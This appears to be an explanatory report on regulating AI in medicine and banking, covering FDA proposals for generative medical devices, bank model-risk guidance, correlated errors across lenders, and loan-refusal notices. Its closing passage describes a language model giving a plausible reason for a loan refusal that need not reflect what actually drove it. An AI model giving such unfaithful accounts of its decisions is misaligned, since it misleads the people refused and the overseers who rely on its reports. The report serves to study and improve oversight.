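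The EU regulation also classifies this kind of software by the harm a bad decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa, which requires an assessment by an outside body. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, it is in class III, the highest class. A chatbot that has to distinguish muscle pain from a heart attack could well be in class III, and the AI Act may add further duties.

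Under British law, whether a product is a medical device also depends on the manufacturer's purpose. The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, said in 2023 that a language model developed only for general purposes is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model that someone adapts for a medical purpose, or directs towards one, is likely to be a device. So the general chatbot on the woman's phone is probably outside device law in the UK and the EU too.

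### How many generative devices the FDA has authorised

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The Congressional Research Service had found the same in June.

One product, from the company UpDoc, is in dispute. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms obtain FDA clearance, describes it as a language model function that the agency cleared in December 2025. The paper also says the product has a conversational interface built around a fixed protocol. If so, both counts might be defensible, because the model would generate the conversation while the protocol determined the medical advice, and the FDA may not regard such a product as a generative device.

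Most AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This suits a new program for reading scans, because many similar programs are already on the market. A company with an open-ended chatbot may find no comparable product. It could then ask the FDA to classify the chatbot as a new type of low- or moderate-risk device or, if the risk is high, go through full premarket approval with clinical evidence.

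The FDA has given several generative AI products a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review. One is a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, which received the designation in March 2026. Others draft radiology reports or analyse pathology images. The FDA also runs a pilot scheme in which companies can collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent, so some patients can receive care from generative AI even though no generative device has been authorised.

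Most generative tools on the market avoid triggering medical device rules, for instance by doing administrative work, according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman. She told MedTech Dive that companies were waiting for the FDA to clarify what it will require, and that no one really wanted to go first.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published in August 2026, is the fullest public account of what the agency might require. The FDA presents it as neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no changes in it, and leaves open whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's 2019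 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

The paper places each function of a product on a grid with two axes. One axis is what the function does, and it has four positions:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease
- giving information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care
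- taking an action under a clinician's supervision
- taking an action with full autonomy

The other axis is the harm that could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes. According to Innolitics, the FDA's examples place advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash low on the grid and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain high on it. The software only gives information in both cases, but a mistake about chest pain can be fatal. Similarly, software that independently prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

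The hospital's chatbot advised the woman to see a doctor within the week, which directs an action even though the action is to wait. Hall Render explains that, in the FDA's view, an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also drift over ten messages from general facts about chest pain to a decision about what to do that night.

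The FDA is also considering whether a function carries more risk when its users are patients, who are less able than professionals to judge whether the output is reliable, or generalists working in a specialist's field. Similar reasoning underlies the decision-support exclusion, though Arnold & Porter caution that the two frameworks do not match exactly.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) presents the grid as a version of the international standard for device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. More autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone. But neither axis measures how often the output is wrong. A chatbot that skips a page in one in 500 records sits at the same point on the grid as one that skips a page in one in five. The grid can indicate how much evidence a maker should supply, but the evidence has to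 establish the error rate.

The grid is unfinished even as a guide to evidence. Covington points out that the FDA does not specify how much testing each region would require or how the regions relate to the three existing device classes. The paper also does not address when a generative function is a device at all, so a health company could not use it to determine whether its chatbot is covered.

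The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model providers, supports the grid's two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, two makers could describe similar products differently. If a slight change in description brought a much heavier burden, makers would also design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. Wang and colleagues made the same complaint about technical thresholds for models.

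The Chamber also objects to treating every tool for patients as riskier. It contrasts software that collects information to discuss at a future appointment with software that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, and the consequences axis can already reflect it. But it does little to help the case of the chest-pain chatbot's maker, since no professional checks the chatbot's answer before it reaches the patient.

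### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment of chatbots before they go on sale, because their possible conversations are too many to test. The approach is modelled on the training of doctors. Medical schools can't examine students on every patient they might meet, so they test knowledge and judgment on a sample of cases, then watch students practise under supervision. The FDA's assessment would have two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

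Benchmarking means running the product through many test cases without involving patients. According to Innolitics, the paper lists ten elements, in four groups, that testers could examine, depending on the product's use and risk.

| Group | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies in time, keeping to the product's purpose when users push against it, admitting uncertainty |
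| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, collecting the relevant information, calculations such as doses, clear communication |
| Generalisability | Stable answers when the wording or order of the input changes, performance across dialects, literacy levels and demographic groups |
| Agentic conduct | Planning tasks with several steps, noticing when a tool has failed, stopping for human approval before anything irreversible |

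This is much closer to the patient's problem than anything in NIST's profile. A competent tester could build the right test from the list, even though it doesn't single out long medical records. She would take records that include a heart operation, move the page describing it to different places in the file, and check whether the chatbot's advice about chest pain changes. Any change would show that the product was losing pages and that the loss affected its advice.

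The test covers the finished product as people will use it, not just the language model. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code, by contrast, a provider evaluates its model and decides whether to release it. The FDA recognises that a device maker may know little about the model it has bought, and asks whether model developers could file confidential information directly with the agency.

The maker would have to set the test cases, scoring method and pass mark in advance, so that it couldn't wait for the results and then choose whichever measure made its product look best, as the employer could with NIST's fairness metrics. Experts independent of both the maker and the model's developer would judge the answers. Another language model could do some of the judging, but it would be expected to be just as independent.

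The FDA acknowledges that publicly available tests also have weaknesses. The questions may have been in the model's training data, so the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. A test may also be so easy that current models all score near the top, or its cases may not resemble the patients who will use the product. The agency is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain test sets and carry out parts of the assessment. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products.

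Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, criticises the FDA for discussing tests at length without explaining how makers of generative products should set their acceptance criteria, or pass marks. She thinks that question should come first. NIST's profile has the same gap, but a device maker has to defend its threshold to a reviewer who can keep the product off the market.

Benchmarks may not predict what happens in a clinic, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. The paper describes five methods, roughly in order of rigour:

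- retrospective evaluation, which runs the product on information from past patients
- shadow deployment, in which the product works alongside real care but nobody acts on its output
- standardised patient interactions, with trained actors playing the patients
- adjudication, in which clinicians judge the product's output on real cases
- a prospective study, which follows patients while the product is in use

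The FDA suggests that not every product would need a prospective study. For questions with no single correct answer, it raises the option of comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. The choice matters because a product could match the median clinician and still make errors that a panel would catch. The agency leaves open how many patients such studies would need, among other questions.

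Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for verification and validation, the checks that device makers already perform. She has a point, and this overlap makes the proposal more credible, because the FDA would be adapting evidence requirements it already uses to a new kind of product, and doing much of that through existing processes.

### Comments from doctors, companies and lawyers

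The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Patients, care providers and device companies all commented (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Groups representing care providers asked the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is convincing for testing before sale, since a hospital cannot rerun a maker's benchmarks for every product it buys. It is less convincing once the product is in use, because only the hospital may know that many of its patients describe chest pain in a second language, or that its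 emergency department sees people whom the chatbot told to wait.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency". It wants the FDA to judge how well a product performs defined tasks under its intended conditions, without implying that software has general, human-like competence. The tasks it suggests include gathering patient information and recognising when a case needs escalation, both of which are already among the FDA's ten elements, so the two sides may disagree less than it seems. But the word could still mislead, because a competent doctor also notices when a question falls outside her knowledge, and a high average score does not guarantee that a chatbot will.

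The comparison with doctors also raises a legal question, because states license doctors and the FDA regulates products in the US. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and expect confusion among regulators. The doubt grows with the product's autonomy, because software that examines a patient and prescribes looks more like a practitioner than software that only shows a doctor a risk score does.

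### Why a model's score is not enough

A chatbot capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues showed this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Using ten medical scenarios written by doctors, they asked participants what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, with options ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

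| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. The transcripts showed that participants left out details the models needed, and that the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, which participants could not tell apart. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients would have predicted these failures.

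The largest gap is in naming the condition, which matters less to a patient than knowing where to go. The models alone identified the right course of action only a little more than half the time, so much of the problem lay with the models themselves. The participants were also acting out a written scenario. Someone with real chest pain knows her own history, can answer follow-up questions about how it feels, and has a far stronger reason to pay attention. But she may be frightened or in too much pain to type much.

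All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A newer model that asked about past operations before offering reassurance might close much of the gap, so the percentages should not be applied to a chatbot on sale today. But the study still shows that a developer cannot use a harder exam to find out whether people get better help from a model, however new it is.

Language models can improve care when the user is a professional. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied an assistant based on GPT-4o at a group of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the research. The clinicians could examine the patient themselves and recognise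 a poor suggestion, so the study does not show that a patient alone at home would benefit. This difference supports the FDA's inclination to treat patients and professionals as different users.

### Twenty emergencies in 1,000 conversations

Suppose the hospital's chatbot has 1,000 conversations, 20 of which concern real emergencies. In benchmark tests, the chatbot recognises 95% of emergencies, so at that rate it would catch 19 of the 20. But if only 60% of the patients with emergencies seek emergency care after using the chatbot, 8 of the 20 would go without it.

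Ordinary failures could produce that result. Suppose 80% of patients with an emergency give the chatbot enough information to recognise it, the chatbot recognises 95% of those cases, and 80% of the patients it warns go. If nobody else goes, the overall rate is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 61%. A perfect model would raise the rate to 64%, which would save fewer than one extra patient in the 1,000 conversations. Getting 90% of patients to give enough information would raise it to about 68% with the same model. The health company could try to do that by changing the questions its chatbot asks, but the model's provider could not.

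Errors among the other 980 people matter too. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but the hospital would soon stop using it. Even if only 10% of the 980 were sent unnecessarily, those 98 people would arrive alongside the 12 real emergencies, and about eight in nine of the chatbot's referrals would be false alarms. The FDA wants testers to count unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies, partly because needless visits use up resources and erode patients' trust over time.

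Rare emergencies also make it hard to prove that a product is safe. If the chatbot missed 1 emergency out of 20 in live use, its measured miss rate would be 5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 25%. To be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 5%, the company would need around 60 emergencies without a miss. At 20 emergencies per 1,000 conversations, that means observing about 3,000 conversations. A benchmark avoids this problem because the tester can include as many emergencies as they like, but it leaves out real patients.

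The FDA's five methods of clinical confirmation differ in how much of a real patient's behavior they capture. A retrospective evaluation can use a real patient's words, but the patient isn't there to answer new questions from the chatbot. In shadow deployment, the output doesn't affect the patient's care, so evaluators cannot learn whether she would have followed the advice. Actors can answer questions, but they work from a script and may mention an operation that a real patient would forget. Clinicians who adjudicate real cases can judge whether the advice was sound, but may never learn what the patient did next. Only a prospective study can follow patients after they get the advice to see whether they go to the hospital. The FDA may reasonably waive such a study for a chatbot that recommends a cream for a rash, but the maker of a chatbot that tells people with chest pain to wait should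 have to run one.

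## How bank regulators have models checked, and where generative models stand

A US bank does not need a regulator's permission to use a lending model, whereas the maker of a medical device often needs the FDA's. Bank regulators expect the bank to check its own model, and they send examiners to judge how well it did so. Banks call this work model risk management. They had reason to do it long before concerns about AI, because a lender whose model underestimates defaults makes loans it should have refused and sets aside too little money to cover the losses.

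From 2011 until April 2026, banks used SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. These two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both documents call for much the same checks on models, but a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. How much this exclusion matters depends on how well the checks would have worked on a language model.

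### How a bank checks a credit-scoring model

A bank may use a conventional model to estimate an applicant's chance of default from her income, debts and payment history. The bank first enters it in an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough information about each to understand the risks. Without this inventory, the risk department might not know the model exists and so couldn't check it.

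The bank then rates the model's importance, which the agencies call materiality. The rating depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, meaning how much business relies on the output. A model that helps decide on $2 billion of consumer loans rates high. One that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on a Friday rates low, and the bank might only list it and watch for changes in how staff use it.

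Reviewers next check conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design suits its purpose. They ask why the developers chose the variables they did, what they assumed and what data they used. A model built entirely on loans from years of low unemployment may fit those years well but fail in a recession, and reviewers can spot that problem before any new loans default.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so the bank expected about 40 defaults, but 70 occurred. If the defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by about six in either direction, so it would be very unlikely to explain an excess of 30. The model may be wrong, or a large local employer may have closed, in which case the defaults were not independent and the model may need only an adjustment.

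Someone other than the model's builders should work out which explanation is right. The agencies call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. A validator whose bonus depends on loan volume is not independent enough, however expert she is. The bank normally finishes validation before it first uses a model. If an urgent need makes that impossible, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The bank keeps monitoring the model for as long as it is in use, because customers, products and the economy change.

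### The same checks on a language model

Now put the bank's other product, the one that reads loan files, through these checks.

A language model's importance is easy to rate, because materiality depends on the use. The same model would rate high for reading loan files and low for tidying up meeting minutes. The general profiles offer no comparable rating by use. The bank's inventory needs only a small change to list each use separately, so that forty uses of one model don't appear as a single line.

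Conceptual soundness is much harder to establish. A reviewer can explain why a scoring model includes an applicant's debts, but no comparable theory explains why a system trained to predict words should read a 60-page loan file without skipping a page. The bank can't inspect the training data either, but vendors of ordinary models also keep their code and data secret. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still validate what it buys, and the agencies accept that benchmarking against other models may sometimes be more practical than examining the theory. The bank could run the same files through a second language model and investigate every disagreement. That would catch a page that only one model skipped, but if both skipped it, their agreement would falsely reassure the bank.

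Outcomes analysis suffers most, because it depends on a fixed task with a right answer that the bank eventually learns. The bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is also true with older scoring models, but it matters more when a model's errors are hard to foresee. Suppose 50,000 people apply in a year and the product skips a page in one file out of 500, or 100 files in total. In 40 of them, the missing page showed unpaid debts, so the bank lent too freely. In the other 60, it showed payments made on time, and the bank refused the loan. Some of the 40 risky loans will go bad and show up in the repayment data, but none of the 60 wrongful refusals will. Outcomes analysis therefore tends to miss errors that wrongly deny people loans, even when it finds those that lose the bank money.

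The bank can avoid this problem by testing only whether the summary reflects every page of the file, a narrower question that does have a right answer. A validator would need to check about 1,500 randomly chosen files and find no skipped pages to be about 95% confident that the product skips a page in fewer than one file in 500. At 20 minutes a file, this would take 500 hours by hand. A large bank can do that once, but would be reluctant to repeat it every time the provider changed the model.

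Independent validators can still challenge a model effectively, though they have less influence over one that the bank can't retrain. Some of the best safeguards don't require the provider's help. Ordinary software can count the pages that reached the model and split long files into short ones, and a validator can require both without knowing how the model works.

### What the agencies changed in April 2026

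The agencies state that non-compliance with the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

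The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management to determine the controls on any tool the guidance leaves out, but they don't describe what those controls should be.

The boundary may also be hard to apply. SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, so a written summary of a loan file might fall outside the definition even without the footnote. But the product might also extract the applicant's income and missed payments from the documents and pass the figures to a conventional scoring model. The scoring model is in scope, and the quality of its inputs is part of its risk. A conscientious validator would have to ask where the figures came from, and would end up testing the language model.

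The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance as making room for responsible innovation. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that SR 11-7 did not fit language models and that applying it rigidly was slowing their adoption, but criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework without replacing it. That criticism is fair, especially because several of the old checks would have transferred with little change. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although it was labelled guidance. That finding concerned Congress's right to review the text and didn't make it binding on banks, but it helps explain why banks may hesitate to trust the new label.

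In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so.

The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, citing three unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. The examiners also asked about vendors and subcontractors, human oversight, plans for failures, and controls such as "kill switches". Banks therefore had to answer questions about their language models before federal regulators had published much guidance on what a good answer would look like.

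### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that introduces a framework for its examiners. The term "super intelligence" follows a recent executive order. It covers everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, so the loan product counts regardless of how capable it is. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already deals with other models.

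It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The last column applies each pillar to the bank's loan product.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the loan product |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can it only recommend a refusal, or also issue one? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much does a wrongful refusal hurt the borrower, and can the bank reverse it? |
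| Control | Human review and monitoring; extensions of model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Does the loan officer open the file before accepting the recommendation? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who hears about it if the product starts skipping pages? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience | Can staff process loans by hand if the bank switches the product off? |
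| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Has anyone outside the lending team tested it on long files? |

Human review also belongs to the oversight pillar, and cybersecurity to resilience.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing the tier on the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has handed over, and how closely people supervise the system, more than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Such an agent might be a few lines of code that pay any invoice matching an order, and a forged invoice could lose the bank money before anyone looked, whereas a bad draft would do harm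 only if a reader missed the problem. Under a computing-power threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act, the sophisticated model would rank as the riskier of the two.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors a bank might weigh, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and whether anyone can explain the output.

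The bank's loan product is hard to place in a tier. It only makes recommendations and an officer decides, which would support a lower tier, but the officer nearly always follows the recommendation. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has the practical ability to intervene. An officer who approves each recommendation in ten seconds is only formally in the loop. An examiner would learn more from the share of recommendations that officers overturn than from the bank's written policy on human review.

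Other components fit language models better than SR 26-2 would have. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast a model changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and how much the bank depends on a provider that continuously updates the model. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Covering rare events is the right approach to an error in one file out of 500, because such an error would barely change the average.

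Most of this advice is worded with "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, reasoning that it changes credit, compliance and operational risks that banks already have to manage. NIST's profile is equally voluntary, but NIST does not send examiners to ask banks about it.

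### State examiners and the Treasury's 230 objectives

According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of the very largest banks, however, have national charters. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state agencies' umbrella group, published its own framework seven weeks before the OCC's. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the framework covers the generative systems that the federal guidance on model risk leaves out.

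The state playbook also covers state-licensed financial firms that are not banks, according to the group's announcement, which Targeted News Service reposted. This matters to the borrower because, after a bank refuses him, he may well apply to a nonbank lender, which the OCC does not examine and which may use the same product.

In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which keeps the four functions of NIST's framework and divides them into 230 control objectives, or statements of what a safeguard should achieve. The framework accounts for how far a firm has adopted AI, so a small bank with one chatbot does not have to start with all 230. A companion glossary, the AI Lexicon, is meant to help executives, risk managers and compliance staff use terms the same way. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* adds that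 the glossary is also intended for bank examiners.

It is easier to hold a particular person responsible for a control objective than for one of NIST's suggested actions. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects examiners to review the objectives much as they already review lists of security controls. They would ask where the bank has implemented each control, who owns it and what the tests showed, and "narrative explanations will not suffice".

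Three of NIST's suggested actions show what this would mean for the loan product. NIST suggests devising a plan to halt a generative system. To satisfy an examiner of the kind Lowenstein Sandler describes, the bank would need a named executive with authority to switch the product off, a switch in its own software, and a record of when someone last tested it. NIST also recommends recording when staff override a system. The bank would need to make someone responsible for that record, and that person would have to explain why loan officers accepted 998 of the last 1,000 recommendations. To follow NIST's advice to compare output with known ground truth, the bank would need a set of test loan files, a dated result and a list of the faults it has yet to fix.

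An auditor could check every one of these additions, which makes them an improvement on NIST's general wording, but none of them sets a limit on skipped pages. Lowenstein Sandler's forecast deserves some caution, because law firms advise banks on this kind of preparation and because the OCC has since given its examiners sixteen components of its own to work from.

### Britain, Singapore and the EU

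Regulators in other financial centres have been less inclined to exclude generative models. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, *SS1/23*, have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The regulator's definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so a model that writes summaries of loan files can fall within it. British validators still face the difficulties with theory and outcomes described above.

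The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would cover AI at all financial institutions and expressly include generative models and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. These steps resemble the first half of American model risk management, except that firms would inventory and rate uses of AI rather than models.

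In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties will cover the loan product whether or not it contains a language model. Banks can meet some of these duties by following the internal governance rules already in banking law. Britain and Singapore rely mainly on supervisors' expectations, so banks have the least room in the EU to decide that a check isn't worth the cost.

### Five lenders with the same blind spot

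Nearly all of these checks cover one firm at a time, so they would miss the "algorithmic monocultures" that NIST warns about in its profile. Under SR 26-2, banks should consider "aggregate risk", including the assumptions, data or methods that several models share, but only across their own models. The OCC states that its framework does not require banks to aggregate AI risk.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all make the same errors, the chance is 1 in 10. Among a million creditworthy people who applied to all five, all five would refuse about 10 people if the errors were independent and 100,000 if they were the same. An examiner who checked only one lender would find a 10% error rate either way.

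This matters even if lenders share only some of their errors. If one common flaw causes a fifth of each lender's wrongful refusals and the rest are independent, about 2% of creditworthy applicants will be refused by every lender. That is 20,000 people in the million, 2,000 times as many as if all the errors were independent.

Real lending lies between these extremes. Lenders have long relied on the same credit bureau files, and often on the same scores, so their errors were never independent. And five lenders with the same language model may give it different instructions, or split up the documents differently, so that only some of them lose the page. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same individuals. Their results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed, and depended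 heavily on how developers had adapted it, so product makers may be able to reduce the problem.

Buying from different providers may help less than a bank would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't estimate how often two models would skip the same page of a loan file, which is a different kind of mistake, but shared errors could still be a problem for a bank that plans to have one language model check another.

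Each lender may also have good reason to adopt a model that leaves the market as a whole worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this mathematically in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), using firms that choose among the same job candidates. If two firms judge the candidates separately, one may hire a good candidate whom the other underrated. If both use the same algorithm, candidates no longer get a second opinion. That loss can outweigh the benefit of using an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. The same reasoning should apply to a borrower who applies to several banks.

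Financial stability bodies have paid attention to shared models, but mostly out of concern for the banks. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets among its main worries in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Bank of England came closer to the borrower's problem in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risk and misprice credit. But its concern was that banks would lose money together, and wrongly refused borrowers scattered across five lenders don't threaten any bank.

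There is little evidence on how many lenders share a model. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. The survey covered every use of AI, not just lending, and it predates most of today's agents. In the US, state attorneys general have raised systemic risk with Congress. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that they want lawmakers to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

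An examiner could run the same fictional loan files through several lenders' products and count the creditworthy applicants whom all the lenders refuse. The OCC and the larger state agencies each supervise enough lenders to try this. A bank acting alone could not, because it doesn't see who else turned its applicants down.

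## Reasons owed to a person refused a loan or a job

A borrower refused by five lenders cannot run test files through their products, but in the US each lender must give him reasons for its refusal, which he can use to look for a mistake. The general profiles recommend a different kind of transparency. A provider that follows NIST's profile might document that its model sometimes skips pages in long files. This warning is useful to a bank, but it is the same for every customer, so the borrower cannot learn from it whether the model skipped a page of his file.

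### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses an application to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. This adverse action notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The creditor has this duty even if another company built the product that recommended the refusal. An applicant who doesn't get a proper notice can sue.

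A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers decisions based on a report from a company such as a credit bureau. It applies to anyone who uses such a report, including employers and landlords, according to a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) circular printed in the Federal Register (2024). The notice required by this law names the company that supplied the report, so that the person refused can check it for errors. The notice seldom helps someone whom an employer rejected on the basis of her own CV, and federal law generally gives her no right to a reason.

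Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply write that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. It must state the factors that actually counted against the applicant, though it need not explain why they matter. The official commentary on the rule suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

A conventional scorecard makes this fairly easy because it awards points for each factor and adds them up. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 300 and the applicant's scores are as follows.

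| Factor | Borrower's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| Recent payment record | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Debt relative to income | 85 | 95 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Total | 215 | 305 | 90 |

The principal reasons are the length of his credit history and his recent payment record. The commentary also allows comparison with the average for all applicants, which can produce a different list. If the averages were 130 points for debt and 95 for payment record, debt would replace payment record as the second reason. Both lists would be accurate, because he scored below the chosen baseline on each factor listed.

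The reason a lender gives can also be its real reason but rest on an error, such as a record that omits four years of repayments. The notice then shows the borrower where the mistake is.

### The CFPB's withdrawn statements on AI

Some credit models are too complex for a lender to simply look up the reasons for a refusal. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. In a later circular, it warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the actual reason for the refusal.

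The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists "multiple guidance items" on notices for AI-based credit denials among the withdrawn documents.

The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complex models. A lender that cannot work out why it refused someone still cannot write a lawful notice. But lenders no longer have an official explanation of how the rule applies to AI, and they may fear the bureau less. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), a note from the law firm Venable, cautions that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents.

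### When a stated reason did not drive the answer

The bank's loan product can produce a reason much more easily than a scorecard can, because anyone can ask the language model to explain its recommendation and get a clear paragraph. Suppose it writes that the borrower's debts are too high for his income. That is a respectable reason for refusing a loan, and the loan officer would probably copy it into the notice. But the model generates the explanation as it does any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the recommendation. If the skipped page led to the refusal, the borrower will waste his time disputing his debts.

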